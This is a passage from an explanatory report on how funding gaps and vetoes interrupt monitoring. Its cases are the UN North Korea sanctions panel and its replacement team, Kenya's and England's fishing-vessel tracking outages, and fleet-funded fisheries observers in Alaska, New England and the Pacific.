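Some OSCE work can avoid the consensus rule. Individual governments pay about €10 million a year for projects in Ukraine through voluntary contributions, which continue whatever happens to the main budget. The OSCE can accept this money only for work that fits an approved programme, so donors cannot restart the monitoring mission just by funding it.

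The fallback also covers only the budget. In 2023 members did not agree on an external auditor until September, and the OSCE's finance committee lost its chair in October. By 3 December 2026 members had approved the next year's funding but had not agreed on a country to chair the organisation. Swiss foreign minister Ignazio Cassis, the chair at the time, warned that the OSCE would be paralysed without a chair, according to Report.az's *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026).

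### The veto on the North Korea panel

The Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006 over its nuclear weapons and missiles. A panel of experts monitored whether states obeyed the sanctions from 2009 and reported twice a year. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel's mandate ran for a year at a time.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed another extension of the panel's mandate. China abstained (tportal, *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*), and the other 13 members voted in favour. The mandate expired on 30 April, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). States still had to obey the sanctions, but the UN no longer had a team of experts checking whether they did.

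Any one of the five permanent members could have ended the panel in this way. Thirteen votes in its favour were not enough to save it. UNMOVIC had an open-ended mandate, so a single permanent member could have kept it open in 2007 by voting against closure.

Money seems to have played no part in the panel's closure. The UN's regular budget paid for the panel, and Russia could close it without cutting that budget, even though the panel was investigating Russia's own conduct. Russia had a strong reason to want less scrutiny. The replacement team's first report covered arms transfers between North Korea and Russia and Russian training of North Korean troops, according to MSMT's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*.

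### A replacement outside the United Nations

Eleven governments created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) calls the team a voluntary collective. Its steering committee first met in Washington in February 2025.

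The MSMT published its first report in May 2025, about 13 months after the UN panel closed. Its second, in October 2025, covered cyber theft and North Korean IT workers who take jobs abroad, and its third, in September 2026, covered other workers sent overseas. The panel published two reports a year, so it would have produced about five in the time since it closed. Its reports also covered the sanctions as a whole, whereas each MSMT report concentrates on one subject. The MSMT reports can be very detailed, but a subject the team hasn't chosen may go without a public update for years.

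MSMT's September report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), shows what the team can do without a UN mandate. It combines information from the 11 governments with public sources. Before publishing, the team told 35 countries what it had found and gave them a chance to respond. The team says it could not independently verify everything in the media reports it used but has high confidence in its conclusions.

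The joint statement in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026) gives an estimate of between 35,600 and 101,280 North Korean workers abroad, nearly all of them in China and Russia. They earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The highest estimate of the number of workers is nearly three times the lowest, which is unsurprising because China and Russia have little reason to help count them. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) gives a single figure of around 100,000, close to the top of the range.

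The participating governments supply the team's information and presumably pay for its work. It has no assessed contributions, and its 2026 report has no section on costs, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effort is or whether it is growing. Russia and China cannot veto its budget, but any member can stop contributing at any time. Losing American or South Korean intelligence would probably do more damage than losing any other member's money.

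MSMT's legal standing is weaker than the panel's. The Security Council had asked all states to cooperate with the panel, but it has passed no resolution asking them to cooperate with MSMT. The panel also included Russian and Chinese experts, which made its findings harder to dismiss as the view of one side. North Korea calls MSMT illegal and says no third party may investigate its dealings with other countries. The two bodies differ less in practical access, because the panel could not make North Korea admit inspectors either.

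The 11 governments can still act on what they find. In October 2026 they and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). These sanctions don't need Russia's approval, but they bind mainly people and companies in the countries that adopt them. Publicity has not obviously deterred North Korea. In January 2026 the United States said North Korea had stolen another $400 million in cryptocurrency in the three months since the team's report on cyber theft, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

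The team's members don't regard it as a full replacement for the UN panel. In September 2026 they asked the Security Council to restore the panel with the same strength and structure as before. Restoring it would require Russia not to use its veto.

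## Fishing-vessel tracking cut off by unpaid bills and supplier disputes

The tracking of fishing boats can stop even when the law is unchanged and the government wants it to continue. In Kenya, an unpaid bill of 16 million shillings (about $140,000) left the government's tracking system off for at least ten months. In England, a supplier stopped passing on boats' positions in August 2025 because, it said, nobody was paying it to do so. By contrast, the inspectors in Iraq, the monitors in Ukraine and the experts on North Korea stopped work because governments ended their mandates.

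### From the boat to the control centre

A tracking device on a fishing boat uses satellite navigation to find the boat's position and records it with the time, speed and course. It sends these reports to the supplier's server at regular intervals. Boats far offshore need a satellite link, but boats near the coast can use the mobile phone network, which is cheaper. The devices on England's small boats use the mobile network, according to the Marine Management Organisation's *I-VMS licence condition requirements for under-12 metre fishing vessels registered in England*.

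The supplier's server then forwards the reports to a government control centre. Staff there can compare a boat's track with closed areas and licence records, and decide whether to call the boat, send a patrol or open an investigation.

Several parties may share the bill. In England, the costs for small boats fell as follows before August 2025.

| Step | What happens | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Device on board | Records position, speed and course | Boat owner, sometimes with a grant |
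| Mobile link | Carries the reports to the supplier | Boat owner, through an airtime contract |
| Supplier's server | Stores the reports and forwards them | The supplier, by its own account |
| Government hub | Receives the reports for fisheries staff | Presumably the government |

The authorities receive nothing if any one of these steps fails. For example, the supplier's server may stop forwarding reports even though the owner has bought a device and paid for airtime and the government has staff ready to monitor the vessel.

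### Kenya's unpaid subscription

Kenya's government subscribed to vessel-tracking data from a French company, Collecte Localisation Satellites (CLS). The data went to a control centre in Mombasa that was supposed to watch an offshore zone of about 230,000 square kilometres. In 2021 fisheries officials told visiting members of parliament that the system had been off since the previous November, according to *Foreign vessels having a field day in Kenyan waters*, a report in the Kenyan newspaper Nation. The government had not paid CLS's fee.

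By August the outage had lasted about eight months. Peter Munya, the minister responsible for fisheries, called the debt of 16 million shillings "little money" and promised to pay it, according to Nation's *State to pay Sh16m ocean surveillance debt this week*. The head of fisheries expected the payment to go through that day or the next.

The debt was still unpaid later that year, when a senator presented a petition complaining that the centre was not working. By then CLS had suspended its service because of more than ten months of arrears, according to Nation's *Kenya fish up for grabs as foreign vessels invade Indian Ocean*.

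The service eventually resumed, but it is unclear when. In March 2022 The EastAfrican's *Low tide for local fishermen as trawlers harvest in high seas* (2022) still described Kenya as struggling to monitor foreign vessels. Government auditors who examined the fisheries service between January and November 2022 found the tracking running but the fees overdue. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Performance Audit on Management of Fishing Activities in Kenya* (2022) warns that the system depended on the goodwill of the supplier, which could disconnect it.

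That goodwill served as a working capital fund, but CLS decided how long it would last and had already cut Kenya off once.

Kenyan officials disagreed about whether there had been money for the bill. Staff at the centre said they had received no funds, while the chairman of parliament's agriculture committee said parliament had been allocating money. Both could be right if the approved money never reached the centre. The auditors found this problem elsewhere in the fisheries service. None of the regional offices they sampled had received money for monitoring and patrols in the five financial years to mid-2022, although the work was in their plans and budgets.

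Responsibility for the system was also divided. The fisheries department bought it, the control centre was at the coast guard, and the Kenya Fisheries Service took over its operation only in July 2021, when the system had been off for about eight months. Each agency could easily have assumed that another would pay.

### What the bill would have bought

The patrol ship MV Doria was Kenya's other main way of monitoring its offshore waters. It cost 1 million shillings a day to run, so the amount owed for the subscription would have paid for 16 days at sea. The ship mostly stayed in port because the government could not, or would not, pay for its fuel and crew. Nation reported in 2021 that the ship had gone out only twice since 2018.

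| Item | Shillings | Compared with the unpaid bill |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid tracking subscription | 16 million | 1 |
| Running the patrol ship for 240 days | 240 million | 15 times |
| Equipping three fish-testing laboratories | 657 million | 41 times |
| The patrol ship itself | 3.5 billion | 219 times |
| Estimated yearly loss to illegal fishing | 11 billion | 688 times |

A patrol ship and a tracking system are more useful together, because a crew that knows where the licensed boats are can go straight to a suspicious one instead of burning fuel searching. Kenya lost both at about the same time and had to rely on neighbours such as Seychelles for information.

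Kenyan law required trawlers to stay at least five nautical miles from shore, but fishermen told The EastAfrican that many came as close as two. Munya replied that the trawlers people had seen were licensed, and that the coast guard would have acted if they had been fishing illegally. The missing position reports could have shown whether licensed trawlers had come too close. Without them, and with the patrol ship in port, the coast guard's inaction was poor evidence that the trawlers had obeyed the law.

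It is unknown how much fish Kenya lost because of the outage. Nation's figure of 20 million tons for 2021 cannot be right, because it is about 130 times the roughly 154,000 tonnes a year that the fisheries department estimates the whole offshore zone could yield. The 11 billion shillings in the table is more plausible, but it is the Kenyan marine research institute's estimate of losses from illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing in an ordinary year, including years when the tracking worked.

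If that estimate is roughly right, the subscription would have paid for itself by preventing about 0.15 per cent of one year's losses. That seems a small share, but tracking covers only boats that carry a working device, and an unlicensed foreign trawler will usually not have one that reports to Kenya. Finding such boats takes patrols, satellite radar images or other signals.

Kenya had bought software for some of these methods too. The auditors found four modules installed in Mombasa, including one for satellite radar images and one for the signals that ships broadcast to avoid collisions, but only the basic tracking module was in use. Nation's reporters used a public tracking website to list more than 230 fishing vessels in Kenyan waters between May and 1 August 2021. Licence records were confidential, so the reporters could not tell which vessels had permission to be there.

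Even when the service was running in 2022, the centre had only one trained operator, who worked eight hours a day. If boats fished around the clock, two-thirds of their activity went unwatched. The operator could check the night's tracks the next morning, but by then it might be too late to send a patrol. Paying CLS on time would have restored the data, but the centre would still have had nobody on duty for the other 16 hours.

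### After the donor project ended

Kenya bought the tracking system in 2017 under the Kenya Coastal Development Project, a $36.6 million programme funded mostly by a World Bank credit. The project closed on 30 June that year. The World Bank's *Implementation Completion and Results Report for the Kenya Coastal Development Project* (2017) lists the project's original targets, which included tracking devices on every licensed vessel in the offshore zone by the end of the fourth year and a 50 per cent rise in government revenue from vessel licences and nearshore fisheries. A project could meet both targets even if the government stopped paying for the system three years later.

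The system seems to have worked for about three years after the project closed, long enough for the project's managers to have moved on and for the final report to have listed the system among the project's results. The World Bank rated the project's outcome "moderately satisfactory" in December 2017, almost three years before the system stopped working.

Donors could have paid for several years of data in advance at modest cost. If the debt of 16 million shillings covered ten months, a year's subscription cost about 19 million shillings, or $168,000. Five years would then have cost about $840,000, or 2.3 per cent of what the project spent. The estimate is rough because the period the debt covered is uncertain. A project with a fixed closing date may also struggle to pay for services that a company will deliver years later. And prepayment would only have postponed the problem unless Kenya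 found a permanent source of money in the meantime, for example by charging the licensed boats.

A second World Bank fisheries project did not prevent the outage. The Bank approved $100 million for it in March 2020, and it took effect that August, three months before the tracking stopped. By July 2023 the project had spent about $24 million, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Status & Results Report* (2023). The report still listed zero surveillance activities against a target of 20, a count that was supposed to include reports from the tracking system. The zero dates from November 2022, when the auditors had found the tracking in use, so it probably reflects delays in the project more than whether the system worked.

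In March 2024 the government invited bids through the second project for new tracking software in Mombasa. The notice, the State Department for Blue Economy and Fisheries' *Ministry of Mining, Blue Economy and Maritime Affairs Tender March 2024* (2024), covers supply, delivery and installation but does not specify who will pay the running costs after the project ends. Donor money was again available for new equipment, less than two years after auditors found the government behind on the subscription for the old system. It is unclear whether Kenya has paid its tracking fees regularly since then.

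Kenya's fish-testing laboratories had similar trouble. In 2013 the government signed a contract to equip three of them, and nine years later none was operating. The auditors found incomplete installation, expired software licences, too few chemicals, and unreliable power and water. Some of these are small recurring costs, like the tracking subscription, but paying them would not have been enough because suppliers had never finished installing the equipment.

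### How England lost sight of its small boats

The Marine Management Organisation (MMO), England's fisheries regulator, wants to track every English fishing boat under 12 metres long. Owners choose which tracking device to buy from those the MMO has approved as meeting its technical standard. It originally approved four. In May 2023 the MMO paused the programme after independent tests found that two of them, the Maritime Systems MS44 and the Satlink Nano, did not meet the standard, according to CMScoms' *MMO resumes inshore vessel monitoring roll-out after Succorfish contract collapse* (2026). It withdrew approval for both, which left the Nemo, made by Fulcrum Maritime Systems, and the SC2, made by Succorfish.

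On 12 May 2025 the devices became a condition of every small boat's licence. They must be on at sea, and their data must reach the government's hub. On 11 August, Succorfish stopped forwarding data to the hub. Its devices still worked and still reported to its own server, so an owner could log in and see a complete track that the regulator could not see.

Succorfish told customers in a letter that it had forwarded the data for more than 12 months without a contract or funding from the MMO. It had paid the whole cost itself and called the arrangement "not sustainable", according to CMScoms' *Monitoring gap emerges as supplier halts vessel tracking data over contract dispute* (2025). It said it would resume only if the MMO signed a service agreement.

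The MMO replied in its *I-VMS Urgent Update* (2025) that forwarding data is "a fundamental and integral part" of the approval Succorfish had accepted for its device. The MMO also said it was disappointed in the company and expected suppliers to keep to the agreed standards.

Both accounts can be true, because a technical standard can require a supplier to forward data without saying who pays for it. The MMO also points out that it is not a party to the contracts between suppliers and fishermen. The owners paid Succorfish for airtime, and the regulator received the data without paying Succorfish for it.

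Succorfish did have an agreement to forward data during part of the period, though with a regional regulator rather than the MMO. Its service agreement with the Devon and Severn Inshore Fisheries and Conservation Authority ensured that the data reached the hub. The authority ended the agreement after the national licence condition came into force, according to its *Vessel Monitoring Devices and the UK VMS Hub* (2025). It probably thought the national rule had made the agreement unnecessary. When the data stopped in August, Succorfish chose not to reinstate it.

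The sum in dispute may have been small, because position reports are short and sending them between servers should cost little, though technical support costs more. Succorfish may have wanted the security of a contract at least as much as the money. It had some bargaining power because its customers had already installed its devices and could not easily switch.

### Ten months without an agreement

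The regional authority had little warning. The MMO told it on the afternoon of 11 August that Succorfish might stop forwarding data, and by the next day both had confirmed that it had stopped. A contract with even three months' notice would have given the regulators time to negotiate or find a replacement while the data kept coming.

By 22 January 2026, more than five months later, the MMO still had no agreement with Succorfish. The MMO advised fishermen to check what their supplier had promised them, and asked those who let their airtime contracts lapse to leave their devices on anyway. Only the Nemo device was still sending data to the hub. The number of boats affected is unknown.

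The licence condition remained in force, but boats with Succorfish devices could not meet it. The MMO could hardly punish owners whose devices were working, so it kept to what it called a measured approach to enforcement. The dispute therefore weakened the rule as well as the monitoring, since owners who had never bought a device could also expect lenient treatment for longer.

Devon and Severn itself needed the data because tracking helps it keep boats that tow nets or dredges out of protected areas. It first let boats with working Succorfish devices continue fishing. It then paid for 35 temporary devices from another supplier at an estimated cost of £7,100, or about £200 each, according to CMScoms' *Succorfish i-VMS data transmission failure continues* (2026). This was a cheap and fairly quick way to restore local monitoring, and it was possible because the authority paid from general reserves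 that it could spend on unexpected needs.

The national regulator, the MMO, had not approved the temporary devices and did not receive their data. The boats also had to keep their Succorfish devices on board to meet the national licence condition, so each carried two trackers, neither of which sent data to the MMO.

The gap may be easier to repair than one caused by a broken device, because Succorfish could still hand over the missing tracks if it kept its records. The tracks might help scientists and planners who want to know where small boats fish, but they would be much less useful for stopping a boat that was dredging in a protected area in October 2025.

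### One supplier for the whole fleet

The MMO gave up on Succorfish and on 4 June 2026 announced an agreement with CLS UK, formerly Fulcrum, to supply Nemo devices. Owners of Succorfish devices would get replacements at no extra cost, according to the MMO's *MMO resumes I-VMS roll-out with CLS UK Ltd* (2026). CLS UK shares its name with Kenya's supplier and appears to belong to the same group.

CMScoms' *MMO urges fishermen to act now as Nemo devices replace Succorfish units* (2026) reports that owners had until 12 July to register for a free replacement. By that date, a boat still waiting for one had sent nothing to the hub for 11 months. The free replacement meant that owners who had followed the rule early did not have to pay twice, while those who had never bought a device had to pay for one themselves. Owners whose devices had lost approval in earlier years had to replace them at their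 own expense.

The old devices were working when the dispute began, but the regulator now has to pay to replace them because each brand reports to its own supplier's server. Kenya avoided this problem in its 2024 tender by requiring the new software to work with the devices already on licensed boats. If the winning bidder later stops the service, Kenya should be able to switch to another company without refitting the fleet.

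The MMO's formal agreement with CLS UK should make a sudden halt less likely, but a halt would now do more damage. When Succorfish stopped, boats with Nemo devices continued to report. If CLS UK stops, the MMO will lose tracking for the whole small-boat fleet at once. CLS UK will also be in a strong position to ask for more money when the agreement comes up for renewal, since the alternative would be to replace every device again.

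The contract for a system that receives vessels' tracking data can also expire while the vessels are still legally required to be tracked. Philippine law bars fishing vessels from operating unless they comply with the government's tracking rules, according to the Inquirer's *Vessel monitoring, key to fight vs plunder of PH seas*. In December 2022, a lawyer wrote to the fisheries bureau to ask what would happen now that its monitoring contract with a British company had expired, according to a report republished by ICSF.

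## Fisheries monitoring paid for by the fishing fleet

England's technical standard required Succorfish to forward tracking data but did not settle who would pay for this. Off Alaska, the law funds fisheries observers mainly through a fee on the value of landed fish. These observers sail with fishing crews and record what the crews catch and throw back. Herring boats in New England were supposed to pay for monitors directly, but the government suspended that scheme in 2023 because it could not afford its own part of the work. Tuna boats in the Pacific help pay for a shared tracking system because they need access to the waters it covers.

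### A percentage of the catch

Section 313 of the Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main US law on ocean fishing, authorises the National Marine Fisheries Service to charge for observers off Alaska (Federal Register, 2025). The act caps the fee at 2 per cent of the value of the catch. The rate was 1.25 per cent until 2021 and is now 1.65 per cent.

The fee pays for what the agency calls partial coverage, in which observers or cameras monitor only some trips. Before the boat leaves port, its owner or operator enters the trip in an online system, which selects trips at random. If the system selects the trip, a company under contract to the agency sends an observer or cameras on the boat record the trip. NOAA Fisheries' *2026 Annual Deployment Plan for Observers and Electronic Monitoring* (2026) forecasts that 1,473 trips will be monitored this way in 2026.

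The agency calculates the fee using standard prices that it publishes for each kind of fish. It invoices fish processors and registered buyers, according to NOAA Fisheries' *North Pacific Observer Program Standard Ex-Vessel Prices*. This is probably easier than collecting from every boat, because the buyers already have records of what they bought.

Larger operations, such as ships that process fish on board, belong to a separate full-coverage group. They have to monitor every trip, and they hire and pay observers themselves.

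The 2026 budget for partial coverage is $4.75 million, made up of fees on fish caught in 2024, expected fees on fish caught in 2025, and whatever federal money the agency can secure. The agency therefore knows roughly how much it has before it decides how many trips to monitor. A bad year for Alaskan fishing leads to a smaller monitoring plan a year or two later, whereas a late payment to the UN or the OPCW can stop work already under way.

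### When fish prices fall

A fee of 1.65 per cent on $500 million of fish raises $8.25 million. If prices fall by 30 per cent and boats land the same amount of fish, the catch is worth $350 million and the fee raises about $5.8 million. The programme loses about $2.5 million, but an observer still costs as much per day as before. A drop in revenue caused by a smaller catch would strain the budget less, because boats would probably make fewer trips and need fewer observers.

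Raising the fee could replace only part of the loss. To collect $8.25 million from the cheaper fish, the fee would have to be 2.36 per cent, which is above the legal cap of 2 per cent. At the cap, it would bring in $7 million, which is 15 per cent too little.

The agency also funds some other monitoring before it pays for at-sea observers. Pollock trawlers in the Gulf of Alaska that carry cameras must record every trip, and observers at the processing plants check every delivery for salmon and halibut. The agency set aside $772,000 for this in 2026, which left about $3.98 million for at-sea observers and for cameras on boats that fish with hooks or pots. If the whole budget fell by 30 per cent and the $772,000 stayed the same, the remaining money would fall by 36 per cent.

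The agency adjusts to its budget by changing the share of trips it selects. The table shows the planned shares for the Gulf of Alaska and for the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands. "Fixed gear" means hooks and lines or pots.

| Boats | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf, fixed gear, observers | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Gulf, trawl, observers | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| Bering Sea, fixed gear, observers | 44% | 20% | 29% |
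| Bering Sea, trawl, observers | 72% | 40% | 53% |
| Gulf, fixed gear, cameras | 24% | 11% | 17% |
| Bering Sea, fixed gear, cameras | 74% | 48% | 39% |

All six shares fell in 2025, three by more than half. Lower fee revenue is a likely reason, because Alaskan fish prices had dropped sharply in 2023, but the shares also depend on how many trips boats make and what observers cost. Five shares rose in 2026, but none returned to its 2024 level.

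If the total number of trips stays the same, selecting 6 per cent of them instead of 13 makes the margin of error on an estimate of discarded fish about 50 per cent wider. The estimate should still be right on average, because the system picks trips at random. So this failure is much milder than Kenya's, where an unpaid bill cut off all the data at once.

Factors other than money also limit the number of trips monitored. In 2024 the agency planned to review 74 per cent of Bering Sea trips by fixed-gear boats with cameras, but reviewed 49 per cent. Coverage of boats with observers there was slightly higher than planned.

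For some other Alaskan fees, the agency sets a new percentage every year based on its costs and the value of the catch, as NOAA Fisheries' *2025 Consolidated Cost Recovery Report* (2026) shows. If prices fall by 30 per cent, the percentage rises by 43 per cent, unless a legal limit prevents it. This protects the monitoring budget, but boats pay a higher rate when they are earning less. With a fixed percentage, the boats' rate stays the same and the monitoring budget falls. A reserve built up in good years could protect both the budget and the boats, but it would have to be large enough to last through several years of low prices.

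### What the fee does not pay for

The 2026 budget covers maintaining cameras and reviewing their video, but not installing or replacing cameras. Congress funds that separately through a grant to a regional fisheries commission, so installing and replacing cameras depends on politicians even though the fleet pays most of the operating costs. If the grant ended, the agency would have to buy cameras with money that now pays for observers, or let the number of working cameras decline.

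The agency also rations cameras. It received requests for ten boats to join the fixed-gear camera group for 2026 and turned down six. Five of those six had no recent fishing history or made too few trips to justify the cost. This saves money, but small operators who would prefer a camera to an observer on board may not get one.

The federal government can also interfere with the use of money that the fleet has already paid. OpenOMB's *North Pacific Fishery Observer Fund*, a federal budget schedule, lists $10.2 million in the observer fund and includes a line for sequestration, an automatic spending cut. Congress failed to fund the government from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the resulting shutdown delayed the final monitoring plan for 2026 until January, the month it was to take effect.

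### Herring boats and a bill of $710 a day

The council that manages New England's fisheries wanted monitors on half of all herring trips. The federal fisheries agency already paid for some coverage, and under a rule it approved in 2020, boats would pay for the rest. The agency would select the trips, and each selected boat would pay a monitoring company for a monitor. The government would cover the administrative costs.

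The agency estimated that monitoring would cost boats $710 a day and could reduce their annual returns by about 20 per cent, according to the D.C. Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court that heard the case. Under the Alaskan system, a boat would owe $710 a day in fees, at 1.65 per cent, only if it landed about $43,000 of fish a day. A herring boat that paid for a monitor on half of its days would pay an average of $355 a day, equal to the Alaskan fee on about $21,500 of fish.

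A daily charge is hardest to afford when catches are poor, because the boat owes the same amount whatever it lands. This makes the monitoring company's income safer, but only if the boats keep fishing. Herring have been scarce in recent years, and the catch limits are now very low. The Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission's *Atlantic Herring Area 1A 2026 Effort Controls* (2026) allows 1,748 tonnes in the inshore Gulf of Maine between June and September, and up to 240,000 pounds a week for each of the largest boats. Sixteen weekly loads of that size would use up the whole quota. However the fee is charged, the cost of monitoring is spread over a small catch.

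Herring fishermen, including the company Loper Bright Enterprises, sued in 2020. They argued that the law let the agency put monitors on their boats but did not let it make them pay for the monitoring. They also said the agency was shifting its costs onto the industry to get around a law that bars agencies from spending more than Congress gives them. A federal judge rejected both arguments in 2021. He rejected the second because boats paid the monitoring companies directly, so the agency was not spending government money, according to Reuters' *Fishermen lose challenge to rule requiring at-sea monitors* (2021).

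That reading of the spending law seems right, but it also shows why the fishermen were worried. If an agency can order companies to pay for monitoring, it can expand the monitoring after Congress has refused to fund it. Controlling the budget would then give a legislature much less control over how much monitoring takes place.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The fishermen lost again on appeal in 2022 and went to the Supreme Court, which heard their case alongside a similar one, *Relentless v. Department of Commerce*. The Court considered whether judges should keep following *Chevron* deference, a much broader question than who should pay for monitors. Under this doctrine, judges had since 1984 accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means.

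The Court set aside the earlier rulings and sent both cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether the agency could charge herring boats. It also said that Congress can still give an agency discretion over how to carry out a law. Judges then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

A district court in Rhode Island applied this exception when it reconsidered *Relentless* in July 2025, and upheld the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Fishermen's Case That Overturned Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld* reports that Judge William Smith found Congress had given the agency discretion to adopt measures "necessary and appropriate" for managing a fishery, including monitoring paid for by industry. The boat owners appealed that September, according to an announcement by their lawyers, New Civil Liberties Alliance's *After Ending Chevron Deference, NCLA Asks First Circuit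 to Reel in Illegal* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. The Loper Bright case is on hold in Washington, according to Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AFP Foundation Files Amicus Brief in Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2026).

Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) argues in its brief to the appeals court that the power to place monitors on boats does not include the power to make fishermen pay the monitors' salaries. The best support for this view is probably the Alaskan fee. The Magnuson-Stevens Act requires a few named groups to pay for observers, including the North Pacific fleet but not herring boats. If the agency could already charge any boat any amount, Congress had little reason to write section 313 and cap the Alaskan fee at 2 per cent.

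The government's side can reasonably argue that paying for a monitor is one more cost of following the rules. Almost every regulation costs somebody money, and an agency that can require a tracking device doesn't usually need separate permission to make the owner buy it. But a tracking device costs about $1,000 once, while a monitor costs $710 a day and works for the regulator. The appeals court could reasonably rule for either side.

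The Alaskan fee faces much less legal risk, because Congress named the region and set the cap. A fee that rests on a general power to do what is "necessary and appropriate" can be challenged in court for years, and during that time neither the regulator nor the monitoring companies can be sure of the income.

### Suspended for lack of public money

The agency suspended the herring scheme because it lacked the resources to run it, not because of the lawsuit. It announced the suspension in November 2022, more than a year and a half before the Supreme Court ruled, and the suspension took effect in April 2023.

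Even if boats had paid for every monitor, the agency would still have had to pay to run the scheme, and it had no fee to cover that cost. Eugenio Piñeiro Soler, the head of the agency, wrote to the council in May 2026 that resources were declining and that the agency was unlikely to have enough for the scheme.

The scheme partly operated from April 2021 to March 2023, and the agency fully reimbursed every boat that took part. Although the rule required industry to pay for monitoring, the scheme became another programme that depended on the federal budget. It never reached its target of monitoring half of all trips, and it produced too little coverage for anyone to judge whether it worked.

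New England has a similar arrangement for boats that catch groundfish such as cod and haddock. Their operators owe money for at-sea monitors, and the federal government reimburses them through a contract. According to the NRCC (2025), a group that coordinates fisheries management in the region, the reimbursement money was close to running out in spring 2025. The commission that handles the payments needed more soon to avoid unpaid invoices. Reimbursement makes an industry fee easier to introduce, but operators come to expect it, and the government may then find it hard to stop.

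The herring rule has not been repealed. In April 2026 the council considered public requests to rescind it and made no change to its plans, according to the New England Fishery Management Council's *April Meeting Summary* (2026). In his letter, Piñeiro Soler asked the council to reconsider and pointed out that the government could start removing the rule on its own. He wrote that removing it would be an important step towards ending both lawsuits. The request was on the council's agenda again in June (New England Fishery Management Council's *NEFMC Agenda* (2026)). If removing the rule ends the lawsuits, the courts may never decide whether the agency can make herring boats pay for monitoring.

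### Access to Pacific tuna

The Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency (FFA), based in Solomon Islands, helps its 17 member governments manage their fisheries. Their waters include some of the richest tuna grounds in the world, and foreign boats do much of the fishing there. To get a licence from a member, a foreign boat must be in good standing on the FFA's shared register. The owner pays a registration charge, and the boat must carry an approved tracking device.

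The charges help pay for a tracking system that the FFA runs for all its members, so each country can see the boats in its own waters without buying a separate system. This matters most for countries such as Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people and a fishing zone larger than France.

Owners pay because they would otherwise lose access to the fish, which is worth far more to them than the fee. In an invented example, if a shared system cost $3 million a year and 1,500 boats registered, each boat would pay $2,000 a year. Large tuna boats typically pay at least $8,000 for a day's fishing in the main grounds, so the fee would equal the price of at most about six hours of access.

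The threat works because the members apply it together. A boat that loses good standing cannot fish in any member's waters, which is much more serious than losing one licence. If one country licensed unregistered boats, owners could fish there and ignore the register.

Income from a flat charge per boat does not fall with the price of tuna, unlike income from the Alaskan fee, but it does fall when boats leave. If 300 of the 1,500 boats left, the system would cost nearly as much to run, so the charge would have to rise to $2,500. The charge also brings in nothing from boats that fish illegally without a licence, although the members still have to look for them.

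Kenya could have charged foreign boats in the same way, provided it kept the money out of its general budget, but it had less to offer them. A government with poorer fishing grounds, or with neighbours that charge less, cannot raise its fees much before boat owners go elsewhere.

### Who hires the observer

An observer whose wages come from a fishing company may be reluctant to report its violations. The risk depends mostly on who chooses the observer's employer and whether the fishing company can switch to another one after a bad report. The American schemes differ on both points.

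| Scheme | Who selects the trips | Who hires the monitoring company | Who pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, partial coverage | Agency, at random | Agency | Agency, mainly from the fee |
| Alaska, full coverage | Every trip is monitored | Boat or processing plant | Boat or processing plant |
| New England herring | Agency | Boat | Boat |

Partial coverage in Alaska best protects observers from pressure by the boats they monitor. The fleet's money goes to the agency, which hires the observer company and assigns observers to trips that the boats did not choose. A captain who dislikes an observer's report can't withhold the fee or switch to a friendlier company. The fleet could still lobby to lower the fee, but that is a slow way to punish an observer.

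Full coverage is more exposed to pressure from the industry, because boats and processing plants choose among three companies with permits from the agency, and a company that wants to keep a customer has some reason to send a lenient observer. This weaker arrangement accounts for 79 per cent of the monitoring days that the agency expects in 2026 (17,461 of 22,110). However, the permits give the agency some control over the companies, and boats cannot save their worst behaviour for unmonitored trips because every trip is monitored. Ships that process fish on board carry cameras as well as observers.

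In the full-coverage group, trawlers with cameras pay the agency a fee to collect and review their video, according to the Federal Register (2026), so the reviewers do not depend on the boat for their next contract. The reviewers still depend on the crew to keep the cameras working. About 10 per cent of Alaska's fixed-gear boats with cameras are on a list for persistently poor footage, for reasons that can include an obstructed view. The agency says these boats do disproportionate damage to the quality of its data, and it can put them on probation or remove them from the camera programme.

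In the Pacific, the observers belong to national and regional programmes. The *Annual Report on the Regional Observer Programme (ROP)* (2026) from WCPFC, the commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific, counts 669 observed trips in 2025. Trips averaged about 40 days on boats that use large encircling nets and 56 days on boats that use long lines. An observer who spends that long with a crew, far from help, can come under pressure regardless of who pays the observer's wages.

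The observer programmes also lost trained people when the commission suspended coverage during the COVID-19 pandemic, because their employment was unstable (WCPFC 2026). The programmes were still rebuilding in 2024. A fee that pays observers only for days at sea saves money when boats stay in port, but it doesn't keep experienced people available for when fishing resumes.

Outside review can catch some weaknesses in how an agency deploys its observers. Independent experts were due to review Alaska's deployment plan in 2026, according to the Federal Register's *North Pacific Fishery Management Council; Public Meeting* (2026). A more direct test of independence would compare observers' reports with camera footage from the same trips to see whether observers hired by boats miss more violations than those hired by the agency. Alaska's processing ships already carry both observers and cameras,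 so some of the evidence for this test may already exist.

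## What the cases share and which funding designs hold up

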